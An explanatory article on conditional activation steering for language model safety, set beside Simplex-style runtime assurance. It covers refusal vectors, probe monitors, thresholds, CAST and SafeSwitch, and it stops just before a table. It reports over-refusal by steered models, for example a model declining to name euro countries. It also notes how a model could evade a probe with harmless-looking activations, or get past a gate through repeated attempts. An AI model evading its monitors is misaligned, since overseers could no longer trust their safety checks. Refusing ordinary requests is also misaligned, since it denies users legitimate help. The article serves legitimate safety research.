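# Conditional activation steering as a runtime safety switch for language models

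## Activation steering, monitors and the question of when to steer

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. Researchers have found that adding one fixed list of numbers at the right point in that computation can make a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request, more or less likely. Because steering takes little compute and takes effect immediately, developers could use it as a safety mechanism in deployed models, for example when a model is about to help with a crime or mislead its user.

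A developer who uses steering this way can apply it to every input or only when a detector flags a risk. The second option resembles what engineers call runtime assurance, in which a safety-critical control system hands over to a trusted backup controller. The choice depends on how steering and detection work and on the errors each makes.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its result with its input, so later layers can still use the results of earlier ones (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*). After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and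 repeats the process.

An activation, also called a hidden state, is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running total that passes from layer to layer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*). A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

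An activation is a vector, a point in a space with (in this case) 4,096 dimensions. Different kinds of text tend to separate in this space. For example, activations for harmful requests lie mostly to one side of activations for harmless ones, and the line from one cluster to the other is a direction. A detector measures how far an activation lies along such a direction, and steering pushes the activation along a direction.

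### How to make a steering vector and add it

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a simple steering method. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted those for "Hate" from those for "Love". Then they added the difference to the model's activations on a new prompt, "I hate you because". The model continued with an insult when it wasn't steered, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when it was.

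A single pair is a noisy source, since two prompts differ in many ways besides the one that matters. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs and averaged the differences. Write hᵢ⁺ for the activation on the example in pair i that shows the behaviour, hᵢ⁻ for the activation on its opposite, and N for the number of pairs. The steering vector is then

v = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

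To use it, the developer chooses a layer and replaces the activation h there with

h′ = h + αv

where α (alpha) sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay as they were.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096. Three requests each give one activation when the model refuses and another when it complies: (3, 1) and (1, 2); (4, 2) and (0, 1); (2, 3) and (−1, 3). Subtracting the second activation in each pair from the first gives (2, −1), (4, 1) and (3, 0), which average to v = (3, 0). The second number differs in opposite directions for the first two requests, so averaging cancels those differences, as intended.

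A new request has activation (0.5, 2). With α = 1, steering moves it to (3.5, 2), among the refusals. With α = 0.5, it moves to (2, 2), on their edge. With α = 3, it moves to (9.5, 2), more than twice as far out as anything in the examples, and the later layers receive an input unlike any that produced the vector. Steering also adds the same vector whatever the request was. With α = 1, a harmless question at (0, 1) moves to (3, 1), where the first refusal was.

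The toy example leaves out the layers after the addition. These layers process the altered activation, so the same vector can have different effects in different contexts, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes.

The choice of examples also matters. Lee and colleagues took 100 ordinary instructions and attached typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs on harmless subjects. They then extracted the main direction of variation, whereas the recipe above takes a plain average. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, contrasted prompts that call for refusal with benign prompts. A vector built this way may partly represent the harmfulness of the request as well as refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to separate the two by contrasting harmful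 prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. These methods need little data, since Joad and colleagues got nearly the same direction from different random samples of 32 prompts of each kind.

### Probes, thresholds and false alarms

A monitor is any detector that scores how risky the current context is. It can be a second language model that reads the conversation, but a much cheaper kind uses the activations that the model has computed anyway. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

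score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The probe fires when the score is above a threshold. With weights (1, 2) and constant −3, an activation of (2, 3) scores 2 + 6 − 3 = 5, and an activation of (1, 0.5) scores 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so a threshold of 0 separates them. The weights come from training on labelled examples, often by logistic regression. This method also converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, so that 5 becomes 0.99 and −1 becomes 0.27. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses logistic regression.

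Such a probe is tiny. In a comparison of harmfulness monitors, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) gives a linear probe with 5,377 parameters an F1 score of 86.9, against 88.2 for a small neural network with about 1.4 million. (F1 combines the share of risky cases caught with the share of alarms that were right.)

At a given threshold, a monitor's detection rate is the share of risky cases on which it fires, and its false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases on which it fires. For example, a monitor might give five risky cases scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and five benign cases scores of 0.75, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

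| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40% (2 of 5) | 0% (0 of 5) |
| 0.60 | 60% (3 of 5) | 20% (1 of 5) |
| 0.45 | 80% (4 of 5) | 40% (2 of 5) |
| 0.25 | 100% (5 of 5) | 60% (3 of 5) |

Lowering the threshold catches more risky cases but also triggers steering on more harmless ones. No threshold catches all five risky cases without false alarms, because their scores overlap with those of harmless cases, and only a better monitor can separate them.

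Researchers often summarize a monitor with the AUROC, a single number that does not depend on the threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate across all thresholds, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen risky case scores above a randomly chosen benign one. The example has 25 such pairs. The two highest risky scores each exceed all five benign scores, the next two exceed four each, and the lowest exceeds two, so the AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80, on a scale where random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

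A deployed monitor has to run at one particular threshold, where it can perform poorly despite a high AUROC. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that detected only 64% of its targets at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) documents harmless model updates that shifted a probe's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while barely changing its AUROC.

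### What goes wrong when steering is always on

The simplest way to use a steering vector for safety is always-on steering, which adds the same refusal vector to every input without a monitor. This can make a model refuse harmless requests. Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector to a small Qwen chat model and asked it to name two countries that use the euro. The model replied that, as an AI language model, it was not able to provide the information.

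Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that the model ought to answer. Models do this even without steering, usually because a harmless request contains alarming words. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, gives the example "how to kill a Python process". *XSTest* (2023) introduced an early set of such prompts, and one configuration of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. Later models have done far better on a different set. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports refusal rates of 3.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 5.4% for Llama 3.3 on 340 safe prompts. A refusal vector that is always on can undo that improvement. Monitors are also prone to mistaking harmless prompts for harmful ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that linear probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful.

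Joad and colleagues measured how over-refusal grows with the strength of the push. They tested Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 that it should answer. With a general safety vector at strength 10, the model refused 95% of the harmful prompts and 25% of the benign ones. At strength 30 the figures were 97% and 59%, so the extra push bought two points of protection for thirty-four points of over-refusal. At strength 60 they were 100% and 99%, and the model was refusing practically everything. (Strengths do not carry over between models. Llama-3-8B reached the same state at 2.5.)

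The refusal rates in this experiment are a poor guide to ordinary use, because half of the test prompts were ones that the unsteered model had got wrong. But wanted and unwanted refusals both became more common as steering strength increased, for all eleven refusal vectors that the team tried. The rise was a little slower for vectors made from incomplete or unanswerable requests. Strength is much like a monitor's threshold in this respect, because changing either one moves both kinds of refusal in the same direction.

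Strong steering also damages the model's text. The usual measure is perplexity, which rises as a language model assigns lower probability to a passage. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measured it on a standard set of Wikipedia articles while steering a model against fabrication. With one vector, perplexity was about 8 at strength 0.5, 48 at strength 1 and 276 at strength 1.5. Random vectors left it near its normal level, which suggests that the damage comes from steering along directions the model uses rather than from disturbance in general.

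Perplexity also fails to detect repetition. Under strong steering, some of the small models in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) repeated a word ("contentment contentment"), and such predictable text has low perplexity. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, avoided this problem by having a large model grade the output and checking a sample of its grades against human ones. When steering succeeded in putting a chosen topic into the text, fluency fell and the model followed its instructions less well, partly because it repeated itself.

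The fraction of tokens steered matters as well as the steering strength. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered a fraction of token positions in Gemma 2 2B to make its output less toxic, and both perplexity and repetition rose steadily as the fraction grew. Steering fewer positions also has a drawback, because the best strength at each steered position tended to be higher.

Weak, always-on steering can be nearly harmless. Turner and colleagues lowered Llama 3's toxicity score from 0.114 to 0.108, while their measure of disfluency rose only from 6.3 to 6.7. But the benefit was also small, and a safety mechanism has to work on a model that would otherwise comply with a dangerous request. Fluent text also doesn't prove that the model's other abilities are intact. Raj found that settings that had passed a set of capability tests could still degrade abilities the tests didn't cover.

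### When to steer

Always-on steering has side effects on every input but helps only on the risky ones. Designers have therefore looked for ways to steer selectively. *GAPS* (2026) treats "when to steer" as a separate design choice, and distinguishes methods that switch the vector fully on or off from methods that scale it with a probe's output. The gate is the rule that turns a monitor's score into a decision about whether to steer.

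There are three main ways to control when a safety intervention acts. The first is conditional steering, which adds the steering vector only when a monitor fires, as in Lee and colleagues' method, CAST. The second is a self-limiting correction, which runs on every token but changes an activation only where it looks unsafe. Herbster and colleagues' version, for example, leaves tokens untouched once they are past a threshold. The third uses a monitor without steering, and when the monitor fires, the system refuses, stops, or hands the case to another model or a person.

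## Runtime assurance in control systems and what it requires

Control engineers often want to use a controller that they cannot prove safe. A neural network may fly an aircraft well in every test and still issue a dangerous command in an untested situation. Testing alone can't rule this out, because commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it happens at most about once in a billion flight hours. In runtime assurance, engineers put a simple mechanism between the controller and the machine to override commands that would lead to danger. They then have to prove only that the mechanism is safe, which is usually much easier. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in cars, aircraft, spacecraft and walking robots.

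### The Simplex architecture

The classic design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s and has four parts. The complex controller does the job well but comes without a proof of safety. It can be a neural network, elaborate software or a human pilot. The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking, and engineers verify it in advance. The monitor watches the state of the machine (its position, speed and so on) and the command that the complex controller proposes. The decision logic chooses which controller's command reaches the machine. Many times a second, the system goes through the same steps:

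1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller computes its own command for the same moment.
3. The monitor checks whether the proposed command would take the machine to a state from which the backup could not recover.
4. The decision logic sends on the proposed command if the machine would stay recoverable, and the backup's command if it would not.

The safety proof covers the backup, the monitor and the decision logic, so engineers can retrain or replace the complex controller without redoing the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a separation of capability from authority. Designers can make the complex controller as capable as they can manage, but it controls the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold.

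### An example from fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this design to fighter jets, with the pilot as the complex controller. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

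On the F-16, the backup is a single manoeuvre, a roll to upright followed by a 5 G pull. According to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed the system with Lockheed Martin, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The Air Force Reserve Command says the recovery starts when this path touches the terrain profile, and the pull continues until the aircraft is clear. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre beforehand, and pilots trust it partly because it matches their training, but it won't be the best escape in every case.

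The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection altogether. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

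The designers also needed to know how late a recovery should start. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Some other machines should act sooner, even if that causes more false alarms. A lift door, for example, should reopen at the slightest sign of a person, because a false alarm does little harm. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy would also fit the ground-avoidance system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

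### The switching condition

Let S be the set of safe states, meaning those in which nothing bad is happening. For an aircraft, these are the states in which it has not hit the ground. Let B be the set of states from which the backup, if it took over at once, could keep the system in S from then on. B is usually smaller than S. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. The car is in S because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't in B because no brakes could stop it in time.

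Write x for the current state, u for the proposed command and F(x, u) for the state one step later if the machine carries out u. The rule is then

use u if F(x, u) is in B; otherwise use the backup's command

If the next state is uncertain, every state that might come next has to be in B.

This rule keeps a system safe for as long as it runs, provided that it starts in B. A proposed command is allowed only if the next state is also in B. When the rule rejects a command, the system is still in B, so the backup can take over and keep it there. The argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller computed u, so it holds even for a malicious controller. It does require that F describe the machine correctly and that the monitor have the correct value of x.

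Suppose a warehouse robot is rolling towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Stopping from speed v takes v²/2 metres, so at this speed the robot is in B only if it is at least 2 metres from the wall. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the robot travels 0.2 metres between checks. At 2.3 metres from the wall, the robot may continue because it will still be 2.1 metres away at the next check. At 2.1 metres, continuing would bring it to 1.9 metres, which is outside B, so the backup brakes.

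| The monitor fires when | Braking starts at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the next state would be outside B | 2.1 m | stops 0.1 m from the wall |
| the robot is within 1 m of the wall | 0.9 m | hits the wall at 1.48 m/s |
| the next state would be a collision | 0.1 m | hits the wall at 1.95 m/s |
| the robot has hit the wall | 0 m | hits the wall at 2 m/s |

Each of these monitors fires exactly when its condition is true, but three of them fail because the condition becomes true too late for the brakes to prevent harm. Even an accurate monitor can at best limit the damage if it fires only once harm has begun.

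Engineers can find B by calculating it in advance, which becomes intractable for systems with many variables, or by simulating the backup while the system runs to see whether it stays safe, as Auto GCAS does. Both methods usually include a margin for error. Designers also need a rule for handing control back, because a system that returns it too readily may switch repeatedly between controllers.

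### Safety filters

Simplex has only two options, the proposed command or the backup's. A safety filter can choose any command in between. It looks for the command closest to the proposed one that still keeps the system safe:

minimize (u − u_proposed)² over all commands u that satisfy the safety constraint

To write the constraint, engineers use a barrier function h, a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A simple version requires that

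(rate of change of h) + h ≥ 0

Far inside the region, h is large, so the constraint lets it fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and the constraint doesn't let it fall at all, so the system can't leave the region.

For the robot, at distance d from the wall and speed v, a suitable function is h = 2d − v², which is zero when the robot has just enough room to stop. If its acceleration is a, h changes at the rate −2v(1 + a), and the constraint becomes a ≤ h/(2v) − 1. The table compares the two designs at several distances when the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and its controller commands it to hold that speed.

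| Distance from wall | Braking under the hard switch | Braking under the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | none | none |
| 4 m | none | none |
| 3 m | none | half |
| 2.1 m | full | 95% |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than the switch, which overrides the controller completely. The better choice depends on whether early interference or an abrupt override does more harm. Filters also need more computation and a model of how each command affects h. They work well at the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that lets outsiders run their own code on its robots. A filter there prevents collisions while changing users' commands as little as possible, so the staff don't have to verify every program.

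A system can use both a filter and a backup controller. Zheng and colleagues suggest using the filter to restrict individual actions when a problem is local, and switching to the backup when the assumptions behind the complex controller no longer hold. Self-limiting corrections for language models work like the filter, and some use barrier functions.

### Checking the backup at run time

Simplex needs a backup that engineers have proved safe, and for many systems they don't know how to build one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes this requirement. The backup can be a neural network that sometimes makes mistakes, because a checker tests each of its plans before the system relies on it.

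The complex controller proposes a command. The backup then produces a plan, a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and brings the machine to a state where it can safely stay, such as parked at the roadside. The checker simulates the plan. If every state is safe, the checker stores the plan and the machine carries out the plan's first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the last plan that passed.

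When the robot is 2.3 metres from the wall, its plan is to hold speed for one step and then brake to a stop. In simulation, the robot stops 0.1 metres short of the wall, so the checker stores the plan. At 2.1 metres, the same plan would make the robot hit the wall, so the checker rejects it and the robot carries out the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake.

Mehmood and colleagues proved that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that the checker is correct and the first stored plan is safe. The system would also be safe if the checker rejected every new plan, so they also proved that the complex controller is never overridden if it proposes only recoverable commands and the backup and checker are as good as possible. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision, but with the checker the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet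 apart.

The approach makes the safety case depend on the checker instead of the backup. The checker needs an accurate model of the system, a definition of safety precise enough to test, and a final state in which the system can safely remain indefinitely.

### When the safety case can ignore the generator

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe. AI developers would like theirs to depend only on the gate (the monitor and decision logic together), so that they could freely update the model behind it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) works out mathematically when this is possible. Its "generator" is whatever proposes the actions, which may be a language model.

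A low error rate on each proposal is not enough. Suppose that a gate wrongly accepts an unsafe proposal 5% of the time. If the generator can try again after each rejection, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k unsafe proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

This comes to 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. Repeated attempts can occur without any intent to cheat, since many systems routinely retry or choose the best of several samples. Retrying makes no difference if the errors always occur together, but a developer can't usually count on that.

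The guarantee has to cover the whole set of actions the gate would accept. With high probability, that set must contain no action that is unsafe or would leave the backup unable to recover. The guarantee then holds however many proposals the generator makes and however it chooses them. If the set contains an unsafe action, a generator that knows the set can always pick it. Wan and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe actions that holds for every generator.

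To keep the whole system safe, they add a certified backup and a rule that the generator has no way to act except through the gate. If αₜ is the chance that the set contains an unsafe action at step t, and η is the remaining risk in the backup's certificate, then

chance of a safety violation ≤ (sum of αₜ over all steps) + η

With 1,000 steps, αₜ = 0.00001 and η = 0.01, the limit is 2%, even if someone replaces the generator with a hostile one halfway through.

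These conditions are hard to meet for a monitor that reads the generator's own activations. Wan and colleagues allow a gate to use information from the generator only if the guarantee holds whatever that information is. For example, the gate may use the generator's output to rule out some of the permitted actions, because this can only shrink the permitted set. But the gate may not skip its checks when the generator reports high confidence, because a generator could always report high confidence.

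If an independent check has already approved an output and the probe can only block it, the probe cannot weaken the check's guarantee. In conditional steering, however, a low probe score lets the model continue without steering, so a model that produced harmless-looking activations while writing something harmful would pass. The safety case would have to show that this cannot happen, or cover only the model on which the developer tested the probe. Even harmless updates can shift a probe's false-alarm rate, so a new version of the model would need new tests.

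A monitor that reads only the finished text avoids this dependence on activations, but it still has to cope with repeated attempts. It may also lack the information to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. Wan and colleagues consider two situations that require different decisions about the same action. Let α be the chance of allowing the action when it is unsafe, β the chance of blocking it when it is safe, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how different the two situations look to the monitor. They proved that

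α + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.2, any gate that uses the same observations and blocks the safe case only 5% of the time must allow the unsafe case at least 75% of the time. For example, a chemist and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words. A system that can't tell them apart can still give an answer that would be safe for both, or hand the question to someone else. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) similarly treats monitoring language models as a problem of partial observation, because a monitor has access to outputs and a few internal signals but not the model's full reasoning.

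### The same parts in a steered language model

The parts of a runtime assurance system have rough counterparts in a language model with conditional steering.

| Part | In Auto GCAS | In a steered language model |
|---|---|---|
| Complex controller | the pilot | the unsteered model |
| State | position, speed and orientation | the conversation so far and its activations |
| Command | movement of the controls | the next token or action |
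| Safe states, S | the aircraft has not hit the ground | the text and actions so far have caused no harm |
| Recoverable states, B | the recovery manoeuvre would clear the terrain | the fallback could still prevent harm |
| Monitor | comparison of the predicted path with the terrain | a probe or a second model |
| Decision logic | start the recovery when the path touches the terrain | the gate |
| Backup | roll upright and pull up | the steered model, a refusal or a human |
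| Return of control | when the aircraft is clear | when the gate switches steering off |

For the analogy to support a safety argument, the language model has to meet five requirements.

The first requirement is a safe set that someone can define. Auto GCAS has a map of the ground, but harm in text depends on meaning and context. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which applies similar ideas to changes that AI agents make to cloud systems, notes that runtime shields usually enforce formal constraints, whereas judgements about meaning remain probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026) borrows the Simplex separation to evaluate language models' advice on industrial plants, but disclaims the formal guarantees of a verified system. Zheng and colleagues point out that a threshold tuned on test data doesn't provide those guarantees either.

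The monitor must also trigger the fallback early enough to prevent the harm, which may mean before the user sees a dangerous instruction or before an agent sends an email.

The fallback must be trustworthy in the states where it takes over. For a steered model, this requires evidence that steering works on risky inputs, including partly written replies, and not just on average.

Switching must itself be safe. It should not leave the model in a worse state than before, and the gate should not chatter (flip rapidly on and off around its threshold).

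Finally, the monitor and the fallback must not depend on the component they guard against. In conditional steering, the probe reads the model's activations and the steered fallback runs on the same weights, so a single fault could disable both.

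## The case for steering only when a monitor fires

Conditional steering can't offer the guarantees of a certified backup controller, so the main argument for it is that it avoids unnecessary side effects. Most chatbot users ask for nothing dangerous, and steering the replies they get has side effects without making anyone safer, so a developer should steer only where it might prevent harm.

The benefit of steering only when a monitor fires depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. The table assumes that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful and uses the refusal rates that Lee and colleagues measured on Hermes 2 Pro, a small open chat model.

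| | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19 | 99 |
| Always-on steering | 98 | 9,088 |
| Conditional steering | 83 | 238 |

Conditional steering lets through 15 more harmful requests than always-on steering does, but it also answers 8,850 more harmless ones. Always-on steering would be the better choice only if one harmful answer did more damage than about 600 wrongful refusals. If only 10 requests in 10,000 were harmful, that threshold would be about 6,000 refusals.

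In general, let p be the base rate, d the monitor's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. Let c be the cost of steering a harmless request and L the loss from failing to steer a risky one. Conditional steering beats always-on steering when

(1 − p)(1 − f)c > p(1 − d)L

The left side of the inequality is the damage avoided on harmless requests, and the right side is the harm from cases the monitor misses. For some risks, such as help with a biological weapon, L could be large enough to reverse the inequality. But few developers would release a model that refuses 92% of harmless requests, so the alternative to a gate is often weak steering or none.

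While the gate is closed, the model produces exactly what it would have produced without the safety mechanism, so the developer's earlier tests still apply. The designers of Auto GCAS similarly ranked non-interference above preventing collisions. Because most users never encounter the steered model, the developer can also steer more strongly than always-on steering would allow.

### How CAST decides

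CAST uses two vectors. The behaviour vector is an ordinary steering vector for refusal. The condition vector represents a type of request, such as harmful requests, and CAST uses it only to determine whether to add the behaviour vector.

Lee and colleagues extracted both vectors from contrasting examples. They averaged activations over only the opening words of the reply for the behaviour vector, and over the whole prompt for the condition vector. For the condition vector, they contrasted, for example, a request for help mocking a Muslim classmate with a request for a list of world religions.

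They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (5, 2) and (5, 0), and two harmless ones have (1, 2) and (1, 0). Subtracting the mean of all four, (3, 1), leaves (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). These points spread twice as far along the first coordinate as along the second, so the first principal component is (1, 0), which is also the direction that separates harmful from harmless.

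However, the method doesn't use labels showing which points are harmful. If the second number had varied by 3 on each side instead of 1, the result would have been (0, 1), a direction unrelated to harm. The examples therefore have to differ mainly in whether they are harmful.

When a new prompt arrives, CAST projects its activation h onto the condition vector c and measures the cosine similarity between h and the projection:

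projection = ((c · h) / (c · c)) × c

similarity = (h · projection) / (length of h × length of projection)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. If c is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. An activation of (0.5, 4) scores only 0.12. An activation of (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, because its projection points the same way as it does. The score therefore measures how close h is to the line through c, on either side of the origin, and a harmful prompt may score higher or lower than a harmless one. (The implementation also compresses the projection with a tanh function, which doesn't change the idea.)

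With a threshold θ, the rule is

h′ = h + αv if similarity > θ; otherwise h′ = h

or the same rule with "<" in place of ">".

A grid search on the training prompts tries combinations of layer, threshold and whether to steer above or below the threshold, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score. The best rule for Hermes 2 Pro was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. For Zephyr, it was to steer when the similarity at layer 2 was above 0.558. Because the best rule differs between models, a developer has to repeat the search for each one. Lee and colleagues chose the steering strength and the layers to steer by hand. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce.

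Half of the training prompts in this search were harmful. If only one in a hundred had been, the same search would probably have produced a stricter threshold, because most alarms at the looser one would have been false.

CAST checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST adds the behaviour vector for the whole reply.

### Results on seven older models

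Lee and colleagues built the condition vector by contrasting 4,050 harmful prompts with 4,050 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A language model had written the harmful prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 45 categories. The researchers then tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

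| Model | No steering | Always-on steering | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |
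| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

These results established conditional steering, and they support the argument that always-on steering has avoidable side effects. On most of the models, CAST kept most of the protection of always-on steering and removed nearly all of the wrongful refusals.

The table also allows an estimate of d, the share of harmful prompts on which the monitor fired. If the harmful prompts it missed were typical, the refusal rate under CAST should equal d × (the always-on rate) + (1 − d) × (the unsteered rate). This gives a d of 81% for Hermes 2 Pro and between 76% and 83% for the other five small models. The monitor therefore missed about one in five harmful prompts on these models, and for most of them this limited safety more than the steering vector did.

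The test was fairly easy for the monitor because the harmful test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and the harmless ones looked nothing like the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "harmful". Dangerous instructions with a warning that used one of these words would therefore have counted as a refusal, which could inflate the refusal rates both with and without steering.

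The models were also weakly protected before steering, and NeuralDaredevil's makers had deliberately removed its refusals. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by comparison, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering. CAST brought models with little safety training to about that level. On the largest model, which already refused 81% of the harmful prompts, CAST raised the refusal rate by only six percentage points.

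### Rules that combine several conditions

A developer may want a model to refuse some topics and not others. Lee and colleagues took 1,300 Alpaca prompts and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to fit each of five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health consultation. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist". They extracted a condition vector for each category by contrasting it with all the others.

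These vectors can be combined into rules. An OR rule adds the refusal vector if any of its conditions holds:

refuse if (hate-speech similarity passes its threshold) or (legal similarity passes its threshold)

Each condition has its own layer, threshold and direction of comparison. Reversing that direction makes the model refuse everything except one topic, which could suit a medical assistant. Such a rule also made the model refuse topics absent from the training data, such as gambling and malware. It worked better when the permitted topic was unlike the rest, so a model limited to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one limited to legal opinions.

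With rules like these, a company could change what its model refuses without retraining it. But every condition in an OR rule adds false alarms. If five conditions each fired on 2% of harmless prompts, and their errors were independent, the rule would fire on 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of them. Rules can also interfere with each other. When Lee and colleagues removed refusals for some topics while adding them for others, the added refusals often became less reliable.

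### SafeSwitch and the start of the reply

CAST judges only the request, so it can fire on a harmful prompt that the model was about to refuse anyway. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, predict whether the reply will be harmful. This requires both a harmful request and a model that complies with it. Two small neural networks read the model's activations and estimate the two probabilities, and SafeSwitch multiplies them:

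P(harmful reply) = P(harmful request) × P(model complies)

SafeSwitch multiplies the probability that a request is harmful by the probability that the model will comply, and turns on its safety mechanism when the product is above 0.5. Suppose a request is harmful with probability 0.95. If the model has a 0.1 chance of complying, the product is about 0.10, and SafeSwitch leaves the model to refuse on its own. If the chance is 0.9, the product is about 0.86, and SafeSwitch intervenes.

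After examining Llama 3.1 8B, Han and colleagues chose to predict separately whether a request is unsafe and whether the model will refuse it. In the model's later layers, the boundary between safe and unsafe requests was nearly perpendicular to the boundary between refused and answered ones, which suggests that the model represents the two properties separately. A single network that predicted harmful replies directly had an F1 score at least four points lower than the two-part approach.

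The network that judges the request is most accurate at the end of the prompt, because the reply only adds noise, while the one that predicts compliance improves once the reply has begun. SafeSwitch therefore takes one reading at the end of the prompt and another after three tokens of the reply. The combined F1 score was above 87 on all four models tested.

When SafeSwitch fires, it replaces the model's last step, the conversion to token probabilities, instead of adding a steering vector. The replacement, which Han and colleagues call the refusal head, is trained on refusals that include an explanation. The gate works as it would with a steering vector, and the model can reuse what it has already computed for the prompt.

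The first version of the paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, compares SafeSwitch with the same refusal head left on permanently. The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered, both for harmful requests (from Sorry-Bench) and for safe requests that sound harmful.

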